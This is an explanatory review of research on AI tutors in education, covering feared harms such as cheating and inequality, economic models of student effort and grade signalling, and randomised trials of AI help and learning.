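# Effects of AI tutoring on education systems: academic cheating, inequality and the loss of human teacher contact

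## What AI tutors are and what harms are feared from them

An AI tutor is a generative AI system set up to teach a student through explanation, questions and feedback. Generative AI produces new text, speech or images in response to a request. Earlier teaching software often followed fixed rules that programmers had written for one subject. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a student with a phone has been able to ask a chatbot about almost any school subject in everyday language, and the same chatbot can do the student's homework. Teachers, researchers and some of the companies that build AI tutors fear that the systems will increase cheating, widen inequality, reduce contact between students and teachers, and replace teachers.

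*Homework Helper or AI Tutor?*, from Stanford University's education research initiative SCALE, opens with the complaint that people use "AI tutoring" as a catch-all term. Products with that label can handle the same question quite differently.

### One algebra question, three responses

Suppose a fourteen-year-old has to solve 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 for homework and gets x = 7, which is wrong. The student multiplied the x in the bracket by 3 but forgot to multiply the 2, so the left side became 3x − 2.

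A general chatbot answers whatever a user asks. If the student pastes in the equation, it will normally give the whole solution: 3x − 6 = 2x + 5, therefore x = 11. The explanation may be excellent, but the student doesn't have to read it, and unless the student mentions their answer of 7, the mistake with the bracket never comes up.

An AI tutor with guardrails, meaning instructions or design features that stop it from giving the answer, would ask for the student's own working. It might then suggest putting 7 back into the equation, which makes the left side 15 and the right side 19. It might also ask what the 3 outside the bracket multiplies, leaving the student to make the correction. But guardrails work only inside the program that has them, so a student tired of hints can open a general chatbot in another window and get x = 11 in seconds.

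In human-supervised AI tutoring, a person checks, edits or delivers what the AI proposes. For example, the AI drafts a hint about the bracket in 3(x − 2), and a tutor reads it before the student does. The tutor may remember the student making the same mistake on Tuesday and send a drawing of three groups of (x − 2) instead. In 2025, Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi tested a system in which tutors reviewed every AI message before it reached a student, according to a Stanford review of the research published by Walker, Fesler and colleagues in November 2026.

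Whether a system is a chatbot or a tutor depends more on how people configure and use it than on the technology. The same model can serve as both, and a student can ask even a general chatbot for a hint.

### From software alone to a human tutor with AI help

*AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a National Student Support Accelerator brief from the SCALE initiative, sorts possible tutoring arrangements by "relational intensity", meaning how deep and consistent the human connection between student and tutor is.

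| Arrangement | Who works with the student | Rating of the evidence, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only tutoring | Software, with no person overseeing it | Emerging; effect unknown |
| AI tutoring with human support | Software leads; a person oversees and steps in | Emerging; depends on implementation |
| Human tutoring with AI support | A live tutor, whom AI assists behind the scenes | Emerging; potentially as good as a tutor alone, or better |
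| In-person or remote tutoring | A live tutor, with no AI in the session | Robust; highly effective |

Human-supervised AI tutoring covers both middle rows. The low rating for software alone rests partly on two randomised trials in two school districts. A randomised trial assigns people or classes to a treatment by chance, so the groups should start out alike, and a later gap in scores that is too large for luck can be attributed to the treatment. In these trials, 40% to 47% of the students left to work alone never used the AI platform. Those who logged on averaged two to five minutes a week. Check-ins by a human raised use, but not reading scores. For AI that helps the tutor, the National Student Support Accelerator cites a study in which students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic when their tutor received live suggestions from an AI, and nine points more likely when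 that tutor had a low rating to begin with.

The Accelerator, which produced this map, has a stake in it because it awards a badge to tutoring programmes that meet its design standards. It also interviewed tutoring companies and AI developers for the brief. The map measures human contact and strength of evidence, not how much students learn. "Unknown" for AI-only tutoring means few people have tested it well.

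### Why tutoring raises hopes

High-impact tutoring has the top rating. It consists of frequent, scheduled sessions with the same trained human, one to one or in small groups. The Accelerator's definition adds groups of no more than four, sessions during the school day, vetted materials and the use of data on each student's progress. It also calls for three or more sessions a week, totaling 90 minutes a week, for at least ten weeks, or a minimum of 15 hours. Education Week (2025) reports that research supports much more tutoring, about 50 hours over a semester, and that schools often struggle to reproduce the conditions of the studies.

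Researchers express the benefits in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. On a test with an average of 500 and an SD of 100, about two thirds of students score between 400 and 600. An effect of 0.2 SD is a gain of 20 points, enough to move a student from the middle of the ranking to about the 58th percentile. *Tutoring*, by Loeb and Robinson, reports that meta-analyses, which pool many studies, put the average effect of tutoring at 0.29 to 0.37 SD. Few school interventions have effects that large.

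The effect of tutoring shrinks as programmes grow. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 randomised trials and found that the effect in large US programmes that used standardised tests was a third to a half of the overall average. In slides from the same project, Schueler, Kraft and Falken (2024) say that policymakers expect 0.4 SD but are likely to get 0.15 to 0.2 SD. Even that range may be too high. During the 2023–24 school year, the University of Chicago and the research organisation MDRC studied more than 17,000 students in eight large US districts and found effects of 0.06 to 0.09 SD, or one to two months of learning, as reported in THE Journal's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025). The Accelerator's brief, by contrast, attributes three to more than fifteen months of learning to high-impact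 tutoring.

The usual argument for AI tutors is that they remove the shortage of tutors, since software can serve any number of students at once. But large tutoring programs fall short partly because students get too few sessions, and a program on a laptop leaves it to the student to start one.

Much of the hope for AI tutors dates back to a 1984 essay by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. In "The 2 Sigma Problem", Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations, or "sigmas", which would take an average student to the 98th percentile. The problem was cost, since no school system can afford a tutor for every child. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, titled his May 2023 talk promoting the AI tutor Khanmigo "The Two Sigma Solution".

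For his 2024 Education Next article *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, Paul von Hippel of the University of Texas reexamined Bloom's sources. Almost all of the evidence came from the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, who ran small, well-designed randomised experiments that lasted three weeks. They chose probability for fourth and fifth graders and cartography for eighth graders because the children knew nothing about these topics. Tutored students finished two standard deviations ahead of students in ordinary classes, but nobody has replicated the result.

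Tutoring was only one part of what those students received. Tutored students who scored below 80% or 90% on a unit quiz also got corrective feedback and a second quiz, which the ordinary classes did not. A comparison group that had the feedback and extra quizzes but no tutor finished 1.1 SD ahead of the ordinary classes. That leaves about 0.9 SD for the tutoring itself, including any effect of the tutors' special training. This is close to normal for a test of this kind. A 1982 meta-analysis found that tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on narrow, researcher-written tests, but by only 0.27 SD on broad standardised ones. In the two large meta-analyses that Education Next cites, one study out of 161 reached two SD. Von Hippel suggests about a third of an SD as a sensible target for AI, and says that achieving it cheaply on a broad test would be a huge triumph.

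### The four feared harms

- Academic malpractice: students break the rules of assessments more often, for example by handing in AI-written work as their own, because an AI can do the work in seconds.
- Inequality: the gap in learning between advantaged and disadvantaged students widens, because advantaged students get better AI tools or more help in using them.
- Loss of human contact: students spend less time with teachers and classmates, because software takes over the explaining, questioning and feedback.
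- Replacement of teachers: schools and governments employ fewer teachers, or give up recruiting the ones they lack, because an AI tutor looks like an adequate substitute.

*Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), a report by Google researchers on the company's own work on AI tutors, lists all four risks. The researchers drew the list from workshops with learners and educators and from earlier literature. They did not estimate how likely or how large any of the risks is.

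Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) discuss the fears about jobs and inequality more fully in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. They start from a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that systems like ChatGPT may lead to "fewer teachers being employed – possibly even none", and give three reasons to doubt this. Past attempts to bring technology into schools have needed strong involvement from teachers, so demand for them could rise. The world already has too few teachers, and UNESCO estimates a shortage of 69 million in 2030. AI tutors may also be poor at the other things schools do, such as teaching children to listen and work together. They think private tutors are more at risk than schoolteachers, because many AI assistants imitate the service that tutors sell.

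Gabriel and colleagues cite the shortage of 69 million teachers as a reason to doubt that AI will displace teachers. The Google report uses the same figure to raise the concern that AI tutors will distract governments from finding those teachers. The harm would then be teaching posts that were never created, which a count of redundancies would miss because nobody would have lost a job.

On inequality, Gabriel and colleagues borrow the phrase "caste system" from Burns, who in 2021 described the usual result of bringing digital technology into education: the wealthiest students get online learning, poorer ones get radio or television, and the poorest get nothing. That pattern predates AI tutors, and a chatbot on a shared phone costs less to provide than a computer room. But Gabriel and colleagues also distinguish having no access from having worse access, such as a free version with fewer features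 or a system that handles the student's language badly, and the lower cost helps only with the lack of access.

### Cheating and homework outsourcing

Cheating here means academic malpractice, which is breaking a rule. Homework outsourcing means letting AI do an assignment instead of doing it oneself, and the student misses the learning whether or not a rule forbids it. Either can happen without the other. If the algebra teacher has no policy on AI, a student who copies out x = 11 hasn't cheated but has learned nothing about brackets. Another student, whose teacher bans AI, might cheat by asking a chatbot why 7 is wrong, but learn to solve the equation by understanding the answer and redoing the exercise by hand.

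Rule-breaking and lost learning require different evidence. Researchers can count the classmate using misconduct files and surveys about rule-breaking, but they will miss the student who copied. To detect lost learning, they need an unaided test, which students take without access to AI, such as a paper quiz that includes 4(x − 3) = 2x + 6. Homework marks can rise in the same month that quiz marks fall. Walker and colleagues similarly distinguish "AI for learning support" from "AI for producing work", and their definitions do not mention rules.

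### How much strong evidence exists

When researchers can't assign people or schools at random, they often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among those who adopted something with the change among those who did not. Suppose ten schools buy an AI tutor and their average score rises from 60 to 66, while in ten other schools it rises from 62 to 65. The buyers gained six points and the others three, so the estimated effect is three points. This method assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally, an assumption that fails if the buyers also hired new maths teachers that year.

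Few studies in this field can separate cause from coincidence. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched a Stanford collection that held over 800 papers in October 2025 and found 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 tested the effect of AI on students in US K–12 schools (kindergarten to the end of secondary school). Much of the research concerned adults, short-term results or constrained conditions such as a single 20-minute experiment.

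By the end of June 2026 the collection had doubled to 1,686 papers. Among the additions, Walker and colleagues found 201 randomised trials and quasi-experiments (studies that compare groups without assigning them by chance). Of these, 32 met their standard, which brought the total to 52. Five of the new studies tested AI with students in US K–12 schools. "Strong" refers to a study's design, and a strong study can still be small. Three of the 32 had 20 to 24 participants. The collection is mainly preprints, and a language model does the first screening, so the reviewers may have missed good work published elsewhere.

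The growth has been uneven too. Most of the new studies took place in colleges and universities, and the number with results in science and technology rose from 3 to 16. Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI narrows or widens educational inequality, and none that settles whether gains in learning last. In some US trials, gains persisted on a second test, but students took it between three days and a week after the lesson.

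## What economic and learning theory predicts

Much of the debate about schools rests on theory because there are so few strong studies. The fears of harm are based on fairly simple arguments about effort, grades, inequality and staffing, and researchers can check the premises. The round numbers in the examples are illustrations, not estimates.

### Effort

Homework gives a student a grade and also practice. A chatbot can supply the grade without the practice. Suppose that exam scores depend on practice in this way:

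exam score = 40 + 10 × hours of own work

Suppose a student scores 40 without studying and gains 10 points for each hour of study, so three hours give 70. An AI tutor that makes each hour 20% more productive raises the gain to 12 points an hour, and the same three hours give 76. If the student cuts back to 2.5 hours, the score returns to 70, and at two hours it falls to 64. A student who leaves all the work to a chatbot scores 40, though their homework marks may be excellent.

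If a student normally studies for three hours and a tutor makes each hour 20% more productive, studying half an hour less cancels the benefit. If the tutor doubled the value of each hour, the student could cut back to 1.5 hours before learning less than without the tutor.

The argument assumes that students learn through their own work and that those with AI are tempted to do less of it. It would fail if students with unrestricted chatbots kept up their own work, or if they cut it well below the break-even point and still did as well on unaided tests.

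*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment with US college students and includes a formal model of why a student might stop working. In the model, the student splits effort between research (reading and searching) and writing an essay. Both produce knowledge, which improves the essay. The student values knowledge and a good essay, but finds each extra unit of effort harder than the last. AI can act as a tutor, which makes research more productive, or as a ghostwriter, which replaces the student's essay.

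With every parameter set to one, a student without AI puts 2 units of effort into research and 3 into writing, and gains 5 units of knowledge. A tutor that makes research 20% more productive encourages the student to do more of it, which raises research effort to 2.4 and knowledge to 5.88. If the student also lets the AI write the essay, research effort falls to 1.2, writing effort falls to 1 (taking notes, for example), and knowledge falls to 2.44. Most of this drop comes from the student reading and writing less, and the rest from the tutor being less useful to someone who reads less. To still gain 5 units while delegating the essay, the student would need a tutor that doubled the return on research.

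The student may delegate even when the AI writes worse. In the same example, without a tutor, the student's own essay would have a quality of 8, but the student would hand in the AI's essay once its quality reached 5.5, because that saves effort. The 20% tutor raises that threshold to about 6.2. A new AI model may be both a better tutor, which discourages delegation, and a better ghostwriter, which encourages it. Students who value knowledge more also delegate less, and schools can increase the value students place on knowledge by giving more weight to exams that test it.

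### Why practice has to take effort

The exam formula treats every hour of work alike, but research on learning suggests that some hours produce much more learning than others. Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of rereading it. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a study of Chinese secondary schools, cites psychological research by Roediger and Karpicke and by Dunlosky and colleagues, which found that practice tests, including exercises like homework, improve retention and prompt more mental effort than passive study.

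Suppose two students each spend five minutes on the equation from earlier, 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5. One reads the worked solution, sees 3x − 6 and may find it obvious. The other has to produce the −6, and so practises the step that went wrong before and finds out whether they can do it.

Effort isn't valuable in itself, though. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) distinguishes "displacement", where AI does the task and removes the practice, from "augmentation", where AI removes peripheral burdens and leaves the core challenge. What counts as peripheral depends on the lesson. A student learning algebra needs to practise multiplying out brackets, but a physics student calculating an acceleration might lose little by letting software do it.

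Missed practice can also make later lessons harder. A student who never learned to multiply out brackets will struggle with quadratic equations, so the starting score of 40 in the exam formula would fall over time. Wei and Zhou (2026) model this effect for childhood in *Economics of Skill Formation under Generative AI*. They divide the harm from passive AI use into an immediate loss and a "cascade" of later losses. In their model, the cascade is larger than the immediate loss at young ages, so delegating work to AI harms the youngest children most. If this is right, an experiment lasting a few weeks will miss much of the harm.

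Teachers matter here because they keep students working. In the exam example, a student with the AI tutor scores 64 after two hours and 76 after three. A teacher who gets that student to do the third hour adds 12 points, twice what the tutor added. Strömberg and colleagues cite trials of older learning software in rural China, where effects were strong only if the people running the programmes followed the protocol and closely monitored use. The US trials in which over 40% of students never opened the AI platform are consistent with this.

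*Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era* (2026) argues that teaching can't be split into separate procedures because it depends on judgment, motivation and social relationships. This is a theoretical argument rather than a measured result. It would be much weaker if students working alone with an AI tutor put in as much effort over many months as similar students with a teacher.

### Skills beyond the classroom

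Several recent economic models extend the argument about effort to working life and to society's stock of knowledge.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that good decisions need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. When people make an effort to learn about their situation, they also add a little to general knowledge. AI advice replaces that effort, so the community loses the contribution. If people readily cut their effort and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though the personal advice remains excellent. In this model, people can be better off with a moderately accurate AI than with a very accurate one.

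The problem also occurs on a small scale in classrooms. When a student asks a chatbot a question instead of asking it aloud, classmates who were too shy to ask don't hear the answer. But the collapse is only a possible outcome under the model's stated conditions. The shared stock of knowledge in the model grows through human effort, so an AI that added general knowledge of its own would weaken the conclusion. Better ways of pooling what people learn also make a collapse less likely.

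In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) find a similar trap in a model without shared knowledge. AI help raises output at a given level of skill, but it also reduces the effort that builds future skill. More AI help can therefore reduce output in the long run. The model assumes that users ignore the effect on their future skills, which is plausible for teenagers doing homework. Aouad and colleagues suggest adding "usage frictions" so that people keep making an effort. The guardrails in an AI tutor are an example.

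In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) study apprenticeships that follow formal education. Juniors often do menial work for an expert in exchange for training. AI now does a growing share of that work, but it can also make a fully trained expert more valuable. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that whether an apprenticeship is profitable depends on which of these effects outweighs the other.

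In the 2025 version of the model, apprenticeships are at least as profitable as before AI if a trained worker with AI produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times what AI produces alone. For example, if a trained accountant with AI produces work worth 300 and AI alone produces work worth 100, the ratio is 3, which is above the threshold. If AI alone reaches 150 and the accountant with AI reaches only 330, the ratio falls to 2.2. Training then gets shorter because the expert has less knowledge left to sell, and further progress in AI could end the apprenticeship altogether.

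An employer uses an apprentice's work and notices when AI can do it more cheaply, but nobody uses a pupil's homework, so a school can keep setting it long after it has stopped giving pupils any practice. Garicano and Rayo's model is more relevant to the jobs students take after school. If the junior jobs disappear, students have less reason to learn the skills those jobs reward.

### Grades as signals

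Employers can infer ability from a grade only if good work is harder for weak students than for strong ones. Economists call this signalling, and the standard model is Michael Spence's from 1973.

Suppose any student would work up to ten hours for a top grade, which requires six points of essay quality. Each point takes a strong student one hour and a weak student two. The strong student works six hours and gets the top grade. The weak student would need twelve hours and so settles for a lower grade, which means grades distinguish the two students.

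Then AI cuts the weak student's time to an hour and a quarter per point. Six points now take 7.5 hours, so the weak student tries for the top grade too. Teachers can separate the two students again by requiring nine points, which would take the weak student more than eleven hours. But the strong student, who still writes unaided, then has to work nine hours instead of six to prove the same ability.

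Once AI cuts the work to a quarter of an hour per point for every student, no standard can separate strong students from weak ones. Any essay demanding enough to deter the weak student, at more than 40 points, also deters the strong one. If half the students are strong, an employer who sees a top grade can infer only a 50% chance that the student is strong. Grades can lose their meaning in this way even where the rules allow AI and nobody cheats.

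Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, derive both stages in a model where people can buy AI output and pass it off as their own. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able people buy none and work harder than they would without AI, because others' purchases raise the standard. In the education case, where submitted work has no value in itself, no student gains from AI as long as the work still reveals ability, and any overall gain goes to the AI industry. Effort approaches zero as the price of AI does. These results depend on bought output building no skill, so they apply to ghostwriting and not to tutoring.

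One remedy is to ask for evidence that AI can't easily produce. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, adds a "hard signal", such as a supervised work trial, to a similar model. Enough supervised work can stop weaker candidates from imitating stronger ones. A little more supervision doesn't always help, because some weaker candidates may still pass as strong and AI companies may change their products and prices in response. Employers can also set harder tests, but these may not be relevant to the job. An engineering student in India told the interviewers for *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026) that job interviews had become "a lot harder than what the actual job might be".

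The clearest evidence that AI can destroy a signal comes from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal with their price. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal tailored one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 lower price. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailored proposals no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job. In a simulated market where written proposals carry no information, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

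The evidence from university grades is less clear. Chirikov examined more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with more writing and coding. The rise was larger where homework counted for more of the grade, which suggests that students were using AI to do it.

Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, used records of 138,386 US students from 2016 to 2025 and found no robust rise in grades in courses that relied on take-home work. To check more directly whether grades still separated strong students from weak ones, they tested whether admission-test scores had become worse at predicting grades in those courses, and found no detectable decline. Instructors had been moving away from take-home work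 since before ChatGPT, which may have protected the grades.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues report that, on a common scale, the difference between their estimates and earlier ones is mostly within the margin of error. More A grades don't prove that the ranking of students has changed. But grades can still correlate with earlier admission test scores while being a poor measure of what students learned in the course. Comparing take-home grades with later supervised exams in the same subject would be a better test. If the two agreed as closely as they did before ChatGPT, the signalling argument would be wrong for that subject.

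### Who gains

AI tutors could widen the gap between richer and poorer pupils even if the poorer pupils who use them benefit more. A group's average gain is the share of pupils with access, times the share of those pupils who use the tutor, times the average benefit per user, so lower access or use among poorer pupils could outweigh their larger benefit.

| Group | Access | Use | Benefit per user | Average gain |
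|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer pupils | 95% | 50% | 0.2 SD | 0.095 SD |
| Poorer pupils | 70% | 30% | 0.3 SD | 0.063 SD |
| Poorer pupils with equal access | 95% | 30% | 0.3 SD | 0.086 SD |
| Poorer pupils with equal use | 70% | 50% | 0.3 SD | 0.105 SD |

Poorer users benefit 50% more than richer ones, but the gap between the groups grows by about 0.03 SD. In this example, getting poorer pupils with access to use the tutor as often as richer ones would close the gap, but giving out devices until access is equal would not. The calculation assumes that new users benefit as much as existing ones, which may be too optimistic because the most motivated pupils usually start first.

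Before ChatGPT existed, Holstein and Doroudi (2021), in *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, gave reasons to expect differences in both access and use. In a survey they cite, 35% of children with only mobile internet often went online to learn about things that interested them, compared with 52% of those with a computer. Even free online university courses mostly attracted people of high socioeconomic status, many of whom already had advanced degrees. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap* (2026) applies the older knowledge gap hypothesis, which holds that better-off groups pick up new information faster, and adds that people may also differ in how they engage with AI output.

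The benefit per user is the most uncertain part. In a randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that AI closed about three quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated participants when everyone had access. The experiment measured this gap in work done with AI, not in unaided tests. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that AI access did not widen the gap between students with strong and weak academic records, but it did open a new gap between those who were good at working with AI and those who weren't.

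AI use can also reduce learning. If every user lost 0.1 SD through homework outsourcing, richer pupils would lose 0.048 SD on average and poorer pupils 0.021, because more of the richer pupils use AI. The gap would narrow, but both groups would learn less. Researchers therefore need to report each group's scores as well as the difference. The prediction of a widening gap would be wrong if poorer pupils' unaided scores rose by at least as much as richer pupils' after AI tutors became available to both.

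### How many teachers schools need

A teacher shortage can protect teachers' jobs when AI takes over some of their work. Suppose schools need 100 teachers and employ 80. If AI does 15% of the work, they need 85, so they are still five short and nobody loses a job. If AI does 25%, they need 75 and have five too many. If the schools had been fully staffed, they would have had 15 too many once AI did 15% of the work.

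However, if AI does 15% of the work, a government could still cancel 15 of the 20 vacancies. Whether pupils lose out depends on whether AI really does the work of those 15 teachers.

Demand for teaching can also change. If schools use the savings for smaller classes or more tutoring, and the work grows by a tenth, they need 82 or 83 teachers even with AI doing 25% of it, so the surplus of teachers becomes a shortage. Budget cuts have the opposite effect. If there is money for only 70 of the 80 teachers, ten lose their jobs even when AI does 15% of the work and schools need 85. The budget cut causes those job losses, although a minister might attribute them to AI.

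Walton Family Foundation's *The AI Dividend* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which US teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week, or about 12% of a 50-hour week. Only 32% of teachers used AI that often, so their savings came to roughly 4% of all teachers' hours, far below the 20% at which jobs would be at risk in the example. Both the tools and their use have grown since 2025.

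Saving teachers time also doesn't let schools cut a matching number of posts. If five teachers each save six hours of marking, they save 30 hours between them, but all five classes still need someone in the room. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others. A teacher who explains, marks and keeps the class working, each at a quality of 0.8, achieves a result of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. If AI takes over the marking at the same quality, and the teacher uses the time to raise the other two tasks to 0.9, the result is about 0.65. If AI replaces the teacher, and explains and marks perfectly but keeps students working at a quality of only 0.4, the result is 0.4, worse than the teacher alone.

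Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up the tasks AI can do overstates job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way. Jobs are not permanently safe in their model, because employers may automate several tasks at once even if AI improves gradually. Schools may also cut posts even when the result is worse. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) finds a bias in its model towards over-investing in educational AI that improves easily measured skills at the expense of other skills. A school system that looks only at test scores could overlook the work its teachers did that tests don't measure.

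If AI displaces teachers, teaching posts or hours should fall in school systems that adopt it compared with similar systems that don't, when pupil numbers and budgets stay the same. If adopters keep recruiting as before, the displacement argument fails, at least for the AI they are using.

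## Randomised trials of AI help and student learning

To find out whether AI makes studying more productive or replaces it, researchers randomly assign some students to get AI help, then test all the students without it. The effects on test scores range from a loss of 0.19 standard deviations to gains of more than half a standard deviation. Most of these trials used models from 2023 to 2025, which are much less capable than the ones students have now.

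### Maths practice in Turkey

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., PNAS, 2025) reports the best-known learning loss. In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on the same material.

One group practised with only their books and notes. Another had a plain chatbot running GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A third had the same model with guardrails. Teachers had written hints for each problem, and the model was instructed to give those instead of the answer.

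Practice scores rose by 48% with the plain chatbot and by 127% with the chatbot that had guardrails. On the exam, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the chatbot with guardrails did about as well as those without AI.

The 17% loss is relative to the comparison group's average. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports the same loss as 0.19 standard deviations, which sounds much smaller. If the average had been 30 out of 100 and the standard deviation 27, both figures would describe a loss of about five points.

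Many students with the plain chatbot just asked it for the answer, and it was wrong about half the time. A current model would rarely get school maths wrong, which would make its explanations more reliable but also make copying more rewarding, so the loss in learning could be smaller or larger today. Students with the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less.

The guardrails group did very well in practice but gained nothing on the exam, which is harder to explain. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them answers. Students may also have relied on the hints for part of the thinking, in which case they had less practice than their scores suggested.

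### Physics at Harvard

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, compared an AI tutor with good classroom teaching. In autumn 2023, 194 students in a Harvard physics course learned one topic at home with the tutor and another in an active-learning class, where students work on problems together while instructors help. Half used the tutor in the first week and attended the class in the second, and the other half did the reverse.

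The tutor ran on GPT-4. The researchers had given it worked solutions and told it to guide students one step at a time. Students' median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor as in class, and they typically spent 49 minutes on the lesson, compared with 60 in class. By one estimate, the effect was between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations. Students also felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor.

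That effect is far larger than nearly all others in this field, probably in part because the test came straight after the lesson and covered only what it had taught. In older research on human tutoring, the largest effects also came from narrow tests written by researchers. The students were also unusually strong, and experts had prepared every problem the tutor discussed. The trial shows that a well-built lesson with AI can beat a well-taught class over an hour, among students like these.

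### Reading economics in Berlin

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested the common advice to read first and ask the AI afterwards. In February 2025, 334 students in a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin had 25 minutes to study a seven-page excerpt from an economics textbook. They then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the AI, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

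Roughly a third of the participants had only the textbook. Another third had the textbook and a GPT-4 tutor that drew on it, and the rest got the same tutor after ten minutes of reading. The tutor came from acemate, a company whose co-founder worked with the researchers on the study.

Access to the tutor raised scores by an average of 0.23 SD across the two tutor groups. Students who had the tutor throughout gained 0.34 SD, while those who had to wait for it gained 0.13 SD, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers had predicted that the students who waited would do best. The gap between the two groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066; a gap this large would occur about 7% of the time if the delay made no difference).

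Students who had the tutor from the start still used the textbook, reading for nearly six minutes before their first question and asking more questions as time went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could, perhaps because they had been saving them up. After the test, they were about as confident as the students who had the tutor from the start, despite their smaller gain.

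The tutor raised scores by about 0.35 SD among students who had done worse on an earlier test and by 0.18 SD among those who had done better, but the sample is too small to establish that these effects differ. Students who cared little about avoiding boredom gained 0.50 SD, while those who cared more gained almost nothing. Fischer and colleagues treat all these differences as suggestive because they checked several traits and had few students in each group.

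### An unfamiliar topic in Vermont

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes, reports an experiment in which some students could use an ordinary chatbot as they liked. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. One group had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open in a browser tab, while the other could search the web but not use AI.

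On five questions immediately afterwards, students with access to AI got about 63% right, compared with 56% for those without, a gain of 0.27 SD. A week later, everyone answered ten new questions without AI, and the access group still scored five percentage points higher. This was also a gain of 0.27 SD, because scores on the longer test were less spread out. Students who had AI in the first session also wrote better unaided essays in the second, in both style and relevance.

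Only about two thirds of the students with access used it. If the whole effect came from them, the gain per user on the first test was about 0.40 SD.

Students with higher prior attainment appeared to gain more in this trial, the opposite of the Berlin result. Students in the bottom quarter by college grades or by score on the SAT, the US admission test, gained only about 0.05 SD, while those in the upper quarters gained about 0.2 to 0.4 SD. But a quarter of this sample is only about 50 people, half of them with AI, so each estimate could easily be off by half an SD, and neither trial establishes which students gain most. The average SAT score was 1386 out of 1600, so even the weakest students in this sample were strong by national standards.

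Contractor and Reyes also had a language model sort the chat logs. Among students who used AI, 49% worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, and 32% had it do the work. A week later, those who worked with it were 0.29 SD ahead of students without AI, and those who had it do the work were 0.19 SD ahead. This difference doesn't show that students learn more by working with AI than by delegating to it, because they chose how to use the chatbot and a gap of 0.10 SD is well within the margin of error for groups this small.

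Students were not allowed to use AI during the tests, and proctors and a survey recorded who broke the rules. On the first test, 4.9% of students in the group without AI cheated, and access to AI raised the rate by 12.6 percentage points. The students with access already had ChatGPT open on their computers, so opportunity may explain some of the increase. The researchers estimate that the extra cheating accounts for at most a third of the gain on that test.

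### Advice on how to use the tool

By late 2025 it was becoming hard to find students who didn't use AI. In an econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile, 95% of the comparison group used a general AI tool for studying. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) therefore tested two kinds of encouragement instead of comparing AI with no AI. Every student had access to the tool, a version of ChatGPT that Gallegos had set up with ten semesters of course materials.

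Before the midterm, a random third of the students got three emails urging them to try the AI tool. Use rose by 11 percentage points, from about half the class, but scores barely changed (+0.05 SD among 303 students). Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the students again, and half got three emails on how to study with the tool. The emails advised them to ask it to reason step by step, have it set practice questions and give feedback, and check its answers. Among 289 students, the advice raised exam scores by 0.22 SD and the pass rate by 13 percentage points, from 65%. The gain came from the written problems, with no visible change on multiple-choice questions.

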